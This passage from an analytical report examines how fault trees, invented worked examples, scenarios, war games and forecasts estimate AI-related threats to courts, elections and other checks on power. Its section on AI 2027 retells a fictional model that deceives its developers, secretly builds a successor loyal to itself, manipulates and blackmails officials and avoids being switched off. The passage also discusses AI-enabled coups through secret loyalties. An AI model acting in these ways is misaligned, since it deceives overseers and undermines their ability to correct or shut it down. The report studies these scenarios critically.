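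A fault tree joins causes with "or" when any one of them is enough, and with "and" when all of them have to happen. A court fails to protect a family whose benefits an agency has wrongly stopped if nobody brings a case, or the ruling comes too late, or the agency ignores the ruling. If these have independent chances of 10, 20 and 5 percent, the court protects the family only when all three obstacles are absent, so the chance of failure is

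1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.316, or about 32 percent.

None of the three obstacles looks alarming by itself, but the chance that at least one occurs is higher than the chance of any single one. An "and" lowers the chance of failure because every event it joins must happen. If an error in the voter roll survives only when two auditors both miss it, and each misses one error in ten, the chance that it survives is 1 percent, provided their mistakes are unrelated. If both use the same software and it overlooks the same names, the chance is close to 10 percent.

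Neither kind of tree includes a branch that its author didn't think of, and readers can't see from the diagram that a branch is missing. Engineers can reduce this problem in a power station by listing its parts and looking up how often each one fails. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can yet divide a modern AI system into parts in this way, and that the system may fail by a route that isn't in the diagram. A tree might cover every way to hack an election database but omit the possibility that an AI agent persuades a clerk to change it.

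Trees also handle time poorly. If a branch records only whether the court ruled against the government, a ruling on the day after the election counts as a success.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented. Over some period, the chance of a serious AI failure is 0.3. On average across countries, the chance that the executive then overreaches is 0.3, the chance that the courts fail to stop it is 0.2, and the chance that the next election fails to correct it is 0.3. An analyst who multiplies these averages gets

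0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0054, or about 1 in 185.

Now add a common cause. In a quarter of countries, checks on power are already weak, and the last three chances are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6. In the other three quarters, they are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. The averages have not changed:

- Overreach: 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.3
- Courts fail: 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2
- Election fails: 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.3

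But the analyst now has to multiply within each group of countries before averaging:

- Weak checks: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.18
- Sound checks: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.004
- Whole chain: 0.3 × (0.25 × 0.18 + 0.75 × 0.004) = 0.3 × 0.048 = 0.0144

The result is about 1 in 69, nearly three times the first answer. An event tree shows where the difference arises.

| How the tree ends | Multiplying the averages | With the common cause |
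|---|---|---|
| No serious AI failure | 0.7000 | 0.7000 |
| AI failure, but no overreach | 0.2100 | 0.2100 |
| Overreach, but the courts stop it | 0.0720 | 0.0630 |
| The courts fail, but the election corrects it | 0.0126 | 0.0126 |
| Neither the courts nor the election corrects it | 0.0054 | 0.0144 |

The first calculation is wrong because it leaves out the evidence each step gives about whether a country's checks are weak. Initially, 25 percent of countries are expected to have weak checks. Overreach is three times as likely in these countries, so they make up half of the countries where it occurs. Across all countries with overreach, the probability that the courts fail is therefore 0.3, not 0.2. Where the courts also fail, five out of six countries have weak checks, which raises the probability that the election fails too from 0.3 to about 0.53. With these two corrections, the product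 is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.53, which again gives 0.0144, apart from rounding.

About 94 percent of the chain's probability comes from the quarter of countries with weak checks, which affects what a government or donor should do. Halving the chance of a serious AI failure everywhere would cut the chain's probability to 0.0072. Repairing the checks in half of those countries would cut it almost as far, to 0.0078, and would also help in crises unrelated to AI.

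The example still assumes that AI failures are equally common in both groups, but a country with weak auditors may also buy poorly tested software. If the chance of an AI failure is 0.6 where checks are weak and 0.2 elsewhere, the average remains 0.3, but the chain's probability rises to 0.0276.

One step in a cascade can also make the next less likely. A blatant power grab might alarm voters who would otherwise have stayed at home. If this cut the chance that the election fails from 0.3 to 0.1, the first calculation would give 0.0018 instead of 0.0054. Analysts therefore have to ask how each event would affect the people involved in the next one, rather than assume that it always increases the danger.

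### Loops in a welfare office

Analysts use a causal loop diagram to show how a later event in an institution can feed back into an earlier one, which a tree can't show because its events only move forward. An arrow gets a plus sign if the cause and effect rise together, and a minus sign if the effect falls when the cause rises. A loop with an even number of minus signs, including zero, reinforces itself, while a loop with an odd number tends to correct itself.

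Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, describe a future welfare system where such loops could form. Citizens' AI agents apply for benefits, and the authorities' agents check the claims, make payments and look for fraud. An authority's agent scores each application for risk. The law may forbid it to use ethnicity, but a postcode or school history can stand in for ethnicity, which is called proxy discrimination. Other agents pick up its warnings and come to share the same expectations about who is trustworthy, so the system ranks citizens although nobody designed it to. Some people then lose support they are entitled to, and trust in the state declines.

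Reputation closes the loop. For example, one office might give a mother a high risk score because of her postcode. The housing office's agent sees the score and asks her for more documents, she misses a deadline, and the missed deadline raises her score at the first office. Every arrow in this loop has a plus sign, so a higher score leads to a still higher one. Appeals form a second loop that counteracts the first, because more wrongful refusals lead to more appeals, and successful appeals remove false warnings from the records.

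The total number of false warnings depends on the balance between the two loops. If 100 false warnings in one year lead to 60 more the next year, 36 the year after, and so on, the total approaches 100 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 250. If appeals clear enough records that each 100 warnings lead to only 30 more, the total is about 143. But if each 100 lead to more than 100, the number keeps growing until something else stops it. Lost trust could push the system in that direction, since people who expect to lose don't appeal.

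A loop diagram alone can't show which of these outcomes will follow, because the signs on its arrows don't indicate how strong or fast the effects are. Those have to be measured, which nobody can yet do for the welfare scenario because Darius and colleagues know of no welfare state that uses interacting AI agents in this way. They base the scenario on experiments in which artificial agents developed shared norms without instructions, and on the record of simpler systems such as SyRI and Robodebt. The full loop has therefore only been argued for, although comparable cases support its first step, the unfair risk score.

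### Routes that meet

Attacks from abroad, seizures of power from within and accidental breakdowns can overlap, although analysts often draw them as separate routes to a weakened state. If a large city loses electricity shortly before a close election, the cause may be unclear for days, and a government that responds to the wrong cause can turn one kind of crisis into another.

Adding up the separate routes can then badly understate the risk. In another invented example, the chance of a blackout before an election is 10 percent, and so is the chance of a credible report that foreign agents have hacked the electoral roll. Both happen together 5 percent of the time. The government postpones the election in 1 percent of cases after a blackout alone, in 2 percent after a hacking report alone, and in 20 percent after both. An analyst who considers each route by itself gets 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.02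 = 0.003. Counting the combination separately gives

0.05 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0115,

which is almost four times as much.

Bales (2025) builds a theory around this kind of interaction in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. A polycrisis is a set of harms that together do more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. Bales argues that AI could cause many harms at once, including disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment, and that their interaction might end in catastrophe. The theory resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis. Bales claims only that this outcome is plausible enough to examine, much as NASA studies ways a mission could fail without expecting each to happen.

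The theory also explicitly assumes that no single actor comes to dominate the world, that change is slow enough for people to respond, and that no AI agent pursues an unlimited goal. Any probability an analyst derives from the theory applies only if these assumptions hold. For example, if they had a 50 percent chance of being true, and the chance of catastrophe under them were 4 percent, scenarios in which they hold would contribute 2 percentage points to the total risk.

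### Rough bands and false precision

Probabilistic risk assessment brings these tools together. It became prominent in aerospace during the Apollo programme, and the nuclear industry uses it to estimate how likely a sequence of faults is to damage a reactor's core. Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted it for AI in a spreadsheet that assessors use to work through a system's abilities, knowledge and connections. For each one, they write scenarios, divide them into steps and estimate the chance of each step given the steps before it. They can also record how a scenario contributes to wider dangers, including the breakdown of governance.

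Assessors have to note the evidence for each estimate and how closely it matches what they are estimating. For example, if testers got past a model's safety filter in 30 percent of attempts, that is only partial evidence of how often real attackers would succeed, because attackers may have more time or less skill than the testers.

Engineers have long records of how pumps and switches fail, but no such record exists for AI. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore use six levels of severity and nine broad bands of likelihood. The top band runs from odds of 1 to 1 down to 1 to 10, and the bottom one covers anything less likely than 1 in a trillion. They admit that people struggle to tell one very small probability from another, that forecasts of rare events are hard to check, and that another team might reach a different result.

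The method also leans towards caution. When assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, the framework uses the highest estimate. Its headline figure is the highest risk level in any scenario, not a total. This is sensible for deciding what to investigate first, but the figure would be the same whether there were one way to weaken a court or ten equally serious ones. A separate table counts the scenarios.

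Broad bands help prevent false precision, meaning numbers that look more exact than the evidence supports. The 0.0144 in the worked example comes from guesses, though it looks like a measurement. Even in the simpler version, if each of the four guesses could be half or twice the true value, the true answer could be anywhere from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 12. Those extremes require all four errors to go in the same direction, which is unlikely if the errors are unrelated. But an analyst who is generally too gloomy or too hopeful about politics will make errors in the same direction.

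*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) uses a computer simulation to model governments after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. In the model, visible crises keep drawing staff and money away from long-term problems, and officials gradually lose the ability to contest what AI systems decide. Without countermeasures, the simulated loss becomes irreversible within 15 to 20 years. Standard countermeasures, such as procedures for challenging decisions, delay this to 25 to 35 years.

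Nobody has observed a government of this kind, so nobody has measured how fast its officials would lose their skills. The modeller chose the rates, and the year counts follow from them. The simulation is still useful because it shows that countermeasures can delay the loss without preventing it. That conclusion may also depend on the chosen rates, and rerunning the simulation with different ones would show whether it does.

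Disagreements are easier to find when analysts use numbers instead of words. Two people can agree that a packed court is "a real possibility" when one means 2 percent and the other means 40. If they write down a figure for each step, they may find that they disagree only about whether the government would obey the court.

### The steps after the last arrow

Many cascade diagrams exaggerate the danger because they stop at the worst point and leave out recovery. The worked example ends when one election fails to correct the executive, but most countries would hold another. If the second election has the same chances as the first, multiplying the averages reduces the probability of lasting damage from 0.0054 to 0.0016. When the calculation includes the common cause, the probability falls only from 0.0144 to 0.0083, because the countries that reach this stage mostly have weak checks, and the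 second election often fails for the same reasons as the first. Assuming an average chance of recovery therefore understates the danger.

Bales deliberately leaves out good outcomes, such as AI that helps defenders of computer systems more than attackers, because the paper is about how things could go badly wrong. This is a reasonable way to search for dangers, but estimating a probability requires considering good outcomes too. A reader who treats such a search as a forecast will be too pessimistic.

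Sienicki and Sienicki treat recovery as a term of its own. Adapted from their subject to checks on power, the formula is

P(lasting loss) = P(crisis) × (1 − P(recovery given crisis)) + P(lasting loss without a crisis).

The last term covers slow erosion, which an event tree that starts with a dramatic failure would leave out. With invented values of 0.10 for a crisis, 0.6 for recovery and 0.03 for loss without a crisis, the total risk is 0.10 × 0.4 + 0.03 = 0.07, and almost half of it comes from loss without a crisis.

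They also warn against judging a safeguard by the recovery rate alone. Suppose that 10 countries in 100 would suffer a crisis, and 6 of them would recover. If a reform that speeds up the courts prevents six of those crises, including five that would have ended in recovery, four crises remain and only one country recovers. The recovery rate drops from 60 to 25 percent, even though the number of countries with lasting damage falls from four to three.

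### Detailed stories and general claims

A detailed pathway can seem more likely than the general danger it belongs to, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Someone might put the chance that a government will cancel a national election in the next ten years at 3 percent. The same person then reads a story in which an AI agent shuts down a payments network, the president declares an emergency, a packed court approves it and the government cancels the election. Because each step makes the next easy to imagine, the reader gives the story a 5 percent chance of happening in the same period. The two estimates can't both be right, because the story is only one of the ways a government could come to cancel an election.

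Sienicki and Sienicki accept a version of this criticism, agreeing that some stories about AI catastrophes are more detailed than the evidence allows. They respond by splitting a story into separate questions about what starts the failure, what spreads it, what could stop it and why nobody could repair the damage.

Another precaution is to estimate the probability of the general event first, from whatever record exists, and then ask how much of it the story could account for. If the chance of a cancelled election is 3 percent and AI would play a part in a third of the cases, the chances of all the AI stories together can add up to no more than 1 percent. If AI makes cancelled elections more common than they used to be, the starting figure may be too low, and the analyst then has to raise it and give a reason.

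Detailed stories remain useful for planning. To rehearse its response, an election office needs a specific event, such as the loss of 9,000 names from the voter roll in the last week of a campaign.

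## Scenario narratives, exercises and forecasts

Analysts can study a cascade of failures before it happens by writing a scenario, running an exercise, or asking forecasters how likely it is. In a written scenario, one team decides how every senator and judge behaves. In an exercise, other people make those decisions and can take events in a direction the designers didn't plan. A forecast estimates the probability of the cascade without describing how it would unfold.

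### Congress, courts and elections in AI 2027

The best-known story of this kind is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that millions of people have read it, including US Vice President JD Vance. The team wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and discarded many drafts.

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which a whistleblower tells the *New York Times* in October 2027 that Agent-4, the best model of a fictional company called OpenBrain, may be deceiving its developers. Congress issues subpoenas. The White House expands its existing contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of executives and officials, which votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. The scenario has two endings, one for each result. The vote is 6 to 4 in both, so two members changing their votes would switch the outcome.

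In the race ending, the committee keeps Agent-4, which secretly designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Leading members of Congress, cabinet officials and generals are soon talking to Agent-5 for hours a day. It slants its advice, brokers favours between politicians and occasionally blackmails an official. Agent-5 could probably stage a coup, but people might still be able to switch it off, so it works through existing institutions. The 2028 presidential election doesn't appear in this ending. By 2029 leaders lead in name only, and in 2030 the AI that has replaced Agent-5 kills almost everyone.

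In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and later shuts it down. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to close five rival companies' AI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing rises from 20 to 50 percent. No court stops this, because nobody sues. The rivals' leaders have agreed to it in return for a place in the merged project. This step is more plausible than it first looks because, as Hamilton pointed out, judges can't act until somebody brings them a case.

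In the slowdown ending, the 2028 election takes place. OpenBrain's new model could be the best campaign adviser in the world, and the committee gives both major parties equal access to it. Some members do this on principle. Others fear that if the committee chose the winner, a colleague would expose them and Congress, the courts and the public would react badly. These checks therefore still restrain some members without having to act. The vice president, who trailed badly in March, wins easily in November.

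That election is less fair than it appears, because in May the public gets a smaller version of the model with secret instructions to improve people's feelings about AI, the main issue of the campaign. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention the secrecy only in a side note. Election observers would probably object even if officials counted the ballots honestly, since voters were judging the government's record on AI with the help of a model instructed to make them feel better about AI.

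Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that much of their scenario is guesswork. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, and they consider later events much less predictable. Their supporting research covers computing, timelines, the speed of AI progress, AI goals and security. It does not cover how legislatures or courts behave under pressure, so the scenario's political steps rest on argument alone.

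*AI 2027* assumes that one company, OpenBrain, dominates the American industry, but several companies were close together at the start of 2026. AI Futures Project's follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), therefore gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind. This matters for checks on power because a single committee can hardly control an industry with three leaders.

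The team has also described the future it would prefer, in which the United States and China make a verifiable deal and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo wants AI companies to be open about everything except their models' parameters, so that outsiders can check their work. Outsiders have no such check on the Oversight Committee in the slowdown ending. Its members can read each other's conversations with the model, but voters learn little more than that the committee exists.

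### A ballot initiative in 2029

*The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026) describes a shorter scenario, with neither superintelligence nor a coup. David Altman, a political scientist in Chile, studies direct democracy, in which citizens vote on laws themselves. In his scenario, unknown backers pay for an AI campaign in a large European country in the spring of 2029. The AI finds widespread anxiety about immigration and the economy, drafts a law for mass deportations and an almost complete halt to new asylum claims, and organises volunteers to collect signatures in days instead of years. Fake personas, including soldiers and worried mothers, argue for the law in thousands of online forums, and a political leader appears to endorse it in a forged recording. The law passes with 58 percent of the vote, and a constitutional crisis and violent protests follow.

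Nobody breaks the voting rules, so it is hard to say whether the check has failed. Altman's own research finds that votes started by citizens can act as safety valves for public anger, but he fears that AI could make these votes dangerous.

The persuasion experiments support some of the early steps, since conversations with AI got people to sign petitions and shifted opinion on a ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. But the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, and many voters hold firmer views on immigration than on psychedelics. Altman's real-world examples are weaker. A forged recording circulated before Slovakia's close 2023 election, but he says only that it may have swayed the vote. Another of his examples, the 2016 Brexit referendum, predates today's generative AI.

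Older scholarship on plebiscites that destabilised democratic institutions gives some support to the final step, from the vote to a constitutional crisis. Altman needed the 58 percent figure for the plot, but no evidence supports it.

The story also leaves out some legal obstacles. Germany and the United Kingdom have no national procedure that lets citizens force a binding vote on a new law. In France, a fifth of the members of parliament must back such a proposal first. Italians can force a vote to repeal a law but not to pass one. The Constitutional Court must first rule the question admissible, and the result counts only if more than half the electorate votes. A campaign could get past some of these obstacles, but each would give its opponents time to respond. The danger is greater in places such as Switzerland and several American states, where citizens can already put their own proposals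 to a binding vote.

### Acting out a contested election

An author can overlook an obstacle like the Italian court, but in an exercise the person playing the judge will probably raise it. The most influential recent exercises about checks on power had little to do with AI. The Transition Integrity Project's *Preventing a Disrupted Presidential Election and Transition* (2020) describes four games played in June 2020 about that year's US presidential election. The 67 players included former governors, campaign staff and journalists. They formed seven teams, including the two campaigns, elected officials of each party, federal employees, the media and the public. A team could try any move, the other teams argued about whether it would work, and referees and dice decided whether it did.

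| Starting point | How the game ended |
|---|---|
| Unclear result | Two men claimed the presidency on inauguration day |
| Clear win for Biden | Trump's team contested the result, then turned to pardons and business deals |
| Trump won the Electoral College but lost the popular vote | Two men claimed the presidency, and western states threatened to secede |
| Narrow win for Biden | Biden took office after four Republican senators broke with Trump |

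Trump's team cast doubt on the official results in every game, and in one it had the attorney general seize postal ballots. Biden's team usually kept to the norms, but in the game where it won the popular vote and lost the election, it withdrew its concession and encouraged the western states to threaten secession.

The real election came within months, and Trump did contest his defeat. In the game with the unclear result, Republican players had argued that Vice President Mike Pence could choose which electoral votes to accept. Trump's lawyers made much the same argument before 6 January 2021, but Pence refused to do it. The games were less accurate about the states. Teams often persuaded state legislatures or governors to send electoral votes that contradicted the popular vote, but in reality no legislature did so.

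The Transition Integrity Project had warned that its games included too few people from state government. The National Task Force on Election Crises, a nonpartisan group, later credited state and local election officials with helping to prevent a crisis. The games also left out legal strategy, so they could not show that judges would reject nearly all of the campaign's lawsuits. An exercise can badly underestimate a check on power if no participant knows how that check works.

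Exercises about a real politician can also become part of the political dispute. Judicial Watch's *The Militant Left's Plan to Disrupt the 2020 Presidential Election* (2020) treated the four games as a plan to seize power. The charge was unfair because the participants were looking for dangers, but Biden's players had made some alarming moves that critics could quote. Conservatives also ran their own games. Claremont Institute's *79 Days Report* (2020) simulated a result so close that the dispute lasted until January, and concluded, as the other project had, that the winner would probably not be known on election night. Agreement between political opponents is better evidence than either exercise alone. In 2024 the Heritage Foundation (2024) ran another set of games under the name Transition Integrity Project.

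### A president who faces slow officials

In 2024, some of the same organisers ran five exercises on what would happen after an authoritarian candidate took office (Brennan Center, *The Democracy Futures Project*, 2024). The 175 participants included retired generals, former members of Congress and people who had served in Trump's first administration. Players on the president's side could use only plans that Trump had publicly supported.

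None of the exercises ended in mass violence. In one, a plan to detain millions of migrants failed for lack of money and facilities. In another, Republican governors joined Democratic ones in refusing to let the president use their National Guard troops against protesters. Government employees slowed other plans by asking about budgets, logistics and legal authority. Courts were less effective, because they allowed most of the president's actions and he sometimes ignored them when they ruled against him, according to The Bulwark's *Democracy Will Suffer a Relatively Quiet Death. We Simulated It* (2024), an account by one of the project's leaders.

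AI played a small part in the exercises described in The New Republic's *I Helped Run “War Games” on Trump’s Plans. They Were Not Reassuring*, an account by a leader of the project. Players used deepfake videos and provocateurs to make peaceful protests look like riots, and the president's team then used the supposed riots to justify mass arrests and sending in soldiers. This differs from the usual worry about deepfakes, which is that they will impersonate candidates. The exercise doesn't show that real viewers would believe such videos, because the players and organisers decided how the public reacted.

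The organisers stress that simulations don't predict the future. Courts have since done better than they did in the exercises. For example, they blocked Trump's worldwide tariffs, though this took months.

The finding about government employees may be the most useful one for people worried about AI, because their questions are the kind of friction that Davidson expects a loyal AI workforce to remove. Organisers could test this by running the same crisis twice, once with people in charge of the agencies and once with AI systems that carry out any order that isn't flagrantly illegal. If the president's team got much further in the second version, the difference would suggest which agencies most need a human who can object.

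### Exercises about advanced AI

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Preparing for Artificial Intelligence and Other Challenges to Election Administration* (2024) draws on five exercises in five US states about how AI might threaten elections. Its advice includes building relationships with the police before an emergency and treating the judiciary as a stakeholder. Involving judges early is sensible, because a judge who first hears about a faulty voter roll three days before the vote has little time to learn how the software works. However, the exercises dealt with the AI tools of 2024 rather than systems that could run a government ministry.

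Games about more powerful AI mostly put players in charge of governments and companies. In *Intelligence Rising*, from the Cambridge research centre CSER, they play elected officials, political advisers and the heads of technology firms over the coming decades. Facilitators who ran 43 games in four years noticed that races between players made the game's world less stable and that companies and governments had trouble agreeing on goals. These are the facilitators' impressions of many different groups, not a count of outcomes under fixed conditions.

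The research organisation RAND has run the largest series of exercises, called Day After AGI (artificial general intelligence). Players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the president's most senior security officials, and have about two hours to recommend a response to an AI crisis. Girven, one of the organisers, counted 52 sessions and more than 1,400 player hours in a year. RAND has since run hundreds of simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

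In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that players disagreed about how much time the government had. Those who thought that the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. This matters for emergency powers because officials who want to avoid scrutiny would have a reason to exaggerate the urgency, and a court could hardly contradict them.

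Other games in the series led to proposals for more permanent powers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes better biological surveillance, monitoring of how dangerous AI spreads, and more intelligence work. Each could save many lives, but measures like these tend to outlast the emergency that prompted them.

The Principals Committee has no seat for a judge or an opposition senator. This is reasonable in a security exercise, but a proposal can then look workable even though nobody has asked whether it is legal. Adding a small team with the power to sue, subpoena officials or withhold funding would show how many of the committee's plans survive those challenges.

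### Simulating an institution under load

Computers can run a simulation thousands of times, far more often than a group of retired generals would repeat an exercise. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend using repeated simulations to stress-test institutions before AI overloads them.

In the simplest standard model of a queue, both the arrival of cases and the time each one takes vary at random. If a tribunal can decide ten cases a day on average, the average time from filing to decision, in days, is 1 ÷ (10 − average daily arrivals), so delays grow sharply as arrivals approach ten a day.

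| New cases a day | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 8 | Half a day |
| 9 | 1 day |
| 9.5 | 2 days |
| 9.9 | 10 days |

Filings rise by less than a quarter from the top of the table to the bottom, but the delay grows twentyfold. A tribunal that copes well with the first wave of AI-written appeals may therefore be much closer to breaking down than its staff realise. The model does not include how people would respond to the delays. Managers might hire staff, judges might hurry, and some claimants would give up.

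Language models could play some of the claimants, clerks and judges in these exercises. The CIA and In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, have already tested software called Snow Globe, in which language models play characters in open-ended war games with or against people. But the characters may not behave like the people they represent. When GPT-4o decided a simulated war crimes appeal, it followed precedent, whereas real federal judges were influenced by sympathy. A simulated court with that flaw might resist a popular president in every run, and an analyst would learn very little from it about real judges. Researchers would first have to check such a simulation against past cases, for example by seeing whether it reproduces how tribunals handled Robodebt.

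### Plain and conditional forecasts

Davidson's "very made up" estimate of a 10 percent chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States shows how people arrive at such numbers. In the AXRP interview, he thinks it fairly likely that a few companies will build the most powerful AI and that their leaders will want more influence. He is less sure that any of them would go as far as creating a secret loyalty, and he doubts it would work, since an army would use hundreds of different AI systems and check them for foreign sabotage. At about 40 percent each, these two doubtful steps have a combined probability of 16 percent, and the rest of the reasoning lowers the figure to around 10 percent.

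While explaining this, Davidson noticed that he might need to add the chance of a president seizing power to the chance of a company doing so, which would raise his total. If each had an independent chance of 10 percent, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent. Davidson acknowledges that his estimate is rough, but it has no end date and no precise test of what counts as a coup, so nobody will be able to judge it right or wrong.

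A plain forecast gives the chance of an event, allowing for everything that might happen first. A conditional forecast gives the chance of the event if something else happens. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 6 percent chance that a certain government will openly defy its highest court by the end of 2030. She also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that, by the end of 2027, the government will let AI agents stop people's benefits without an official's approval. If it does, she puts the chance of defiance at 14 percent, and if it doesn't, at 4 percent. The numbers agree with her plain forecast, since

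0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.

They also make the automation of benefits a good early sign to watch. Now suppose her estimate would be 6.2 percent if a deepfake of the prime minister reached ten million people and 5.8 percent if none did. The deepfake would get far more press coverage, but it would hardly change her estimate.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, has developed a technique called conditional trees. Experts suggest earlier events that would change their view of a distant outcome. Forecasters then estimate how likely the outcome is with and without each event, and the researchers keep the events whose occurrence or absence would change the estimates most. The institute tried the technique on the risk that AI causes human extinction, but it would suit forecasts about courts and elections at least as well, because early signs that these institutions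 are weakening are easier to observe.

Conditional forecasts are easy to misread as claims about causes. A government that lets AI stop benefits without approval may already dislike judges. In that case, banning the practice would not lower the risk from 14 percent to 4 percent. Also, only one of the two estimates can be tested. If the government never adopts the practice, nobody will find out whether 14 percent was a good estimate.

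In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions, were among those who missed by the most. This is a reason to expect that AI could replace officials or soldiers sooner. But it is weak evidence of how well anyone can predict what judges and voters would do next, because a forecaster who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics might still understand Turkish courts very well.

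Skill at predicting institutions is also harder to measure than skill at predicting AI progress, because new AI test results come out every month but democracies rarely start to decline. Suppose one forecaster thinks each democracy has a 2 percent chance of starting to decline in a given year, and another thinks the chance is 4 percent. Among 50 democracies, the first expects one decline in the next year and the second expects two. A single year's results will hardly show which forecaster is better.

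### From endings to early signs

The endings of exercises don't show how likely those outcomes are. Two of the four games in 2020 ended with two men claiming the presidency, but this doesn't mean that the risk was 50 percent. The organisers chose the starting points because they were dangerous, and the players had good reason to try something dramatic. Even if the games had been a fair sample of possible elections, two out of four would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 93 percent. Running more games would narrow that range but wouldn't remove the bias. Forecasts give probabilities, but these measure what the forecasters believe, and there are few past cases involving AI and courts that could correct those beliefs.

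The methods are more useful for finding things an analyst would have missed. The argument about Pence's powers came up in the 2020 games months before anyone used it in earnest, which gave lawyers time to prepare an answer. RAND's players revealed that a disagreement about procedure stemmed from one about the speed of AI. *AI 2027* offers early signs specific enough to check. For instance, 20 percent of Americans in the story name AI as the country's most important problem by October 2027. In a real poll around the 2026 midterms, less than half a percent named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote. Public concern would have to grow very quickly to match the story.

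Forecasters could take more questions from these stories and give each one a deadline. For example, they could estimate how likely the US government is to use the Defense Production Act to close or merge an AI company's projects by the end of 2027, and how likely anyone is to challenge that move in court within a month. Both questions would have clear answers long before anyone knew whether the courts had lost any power.
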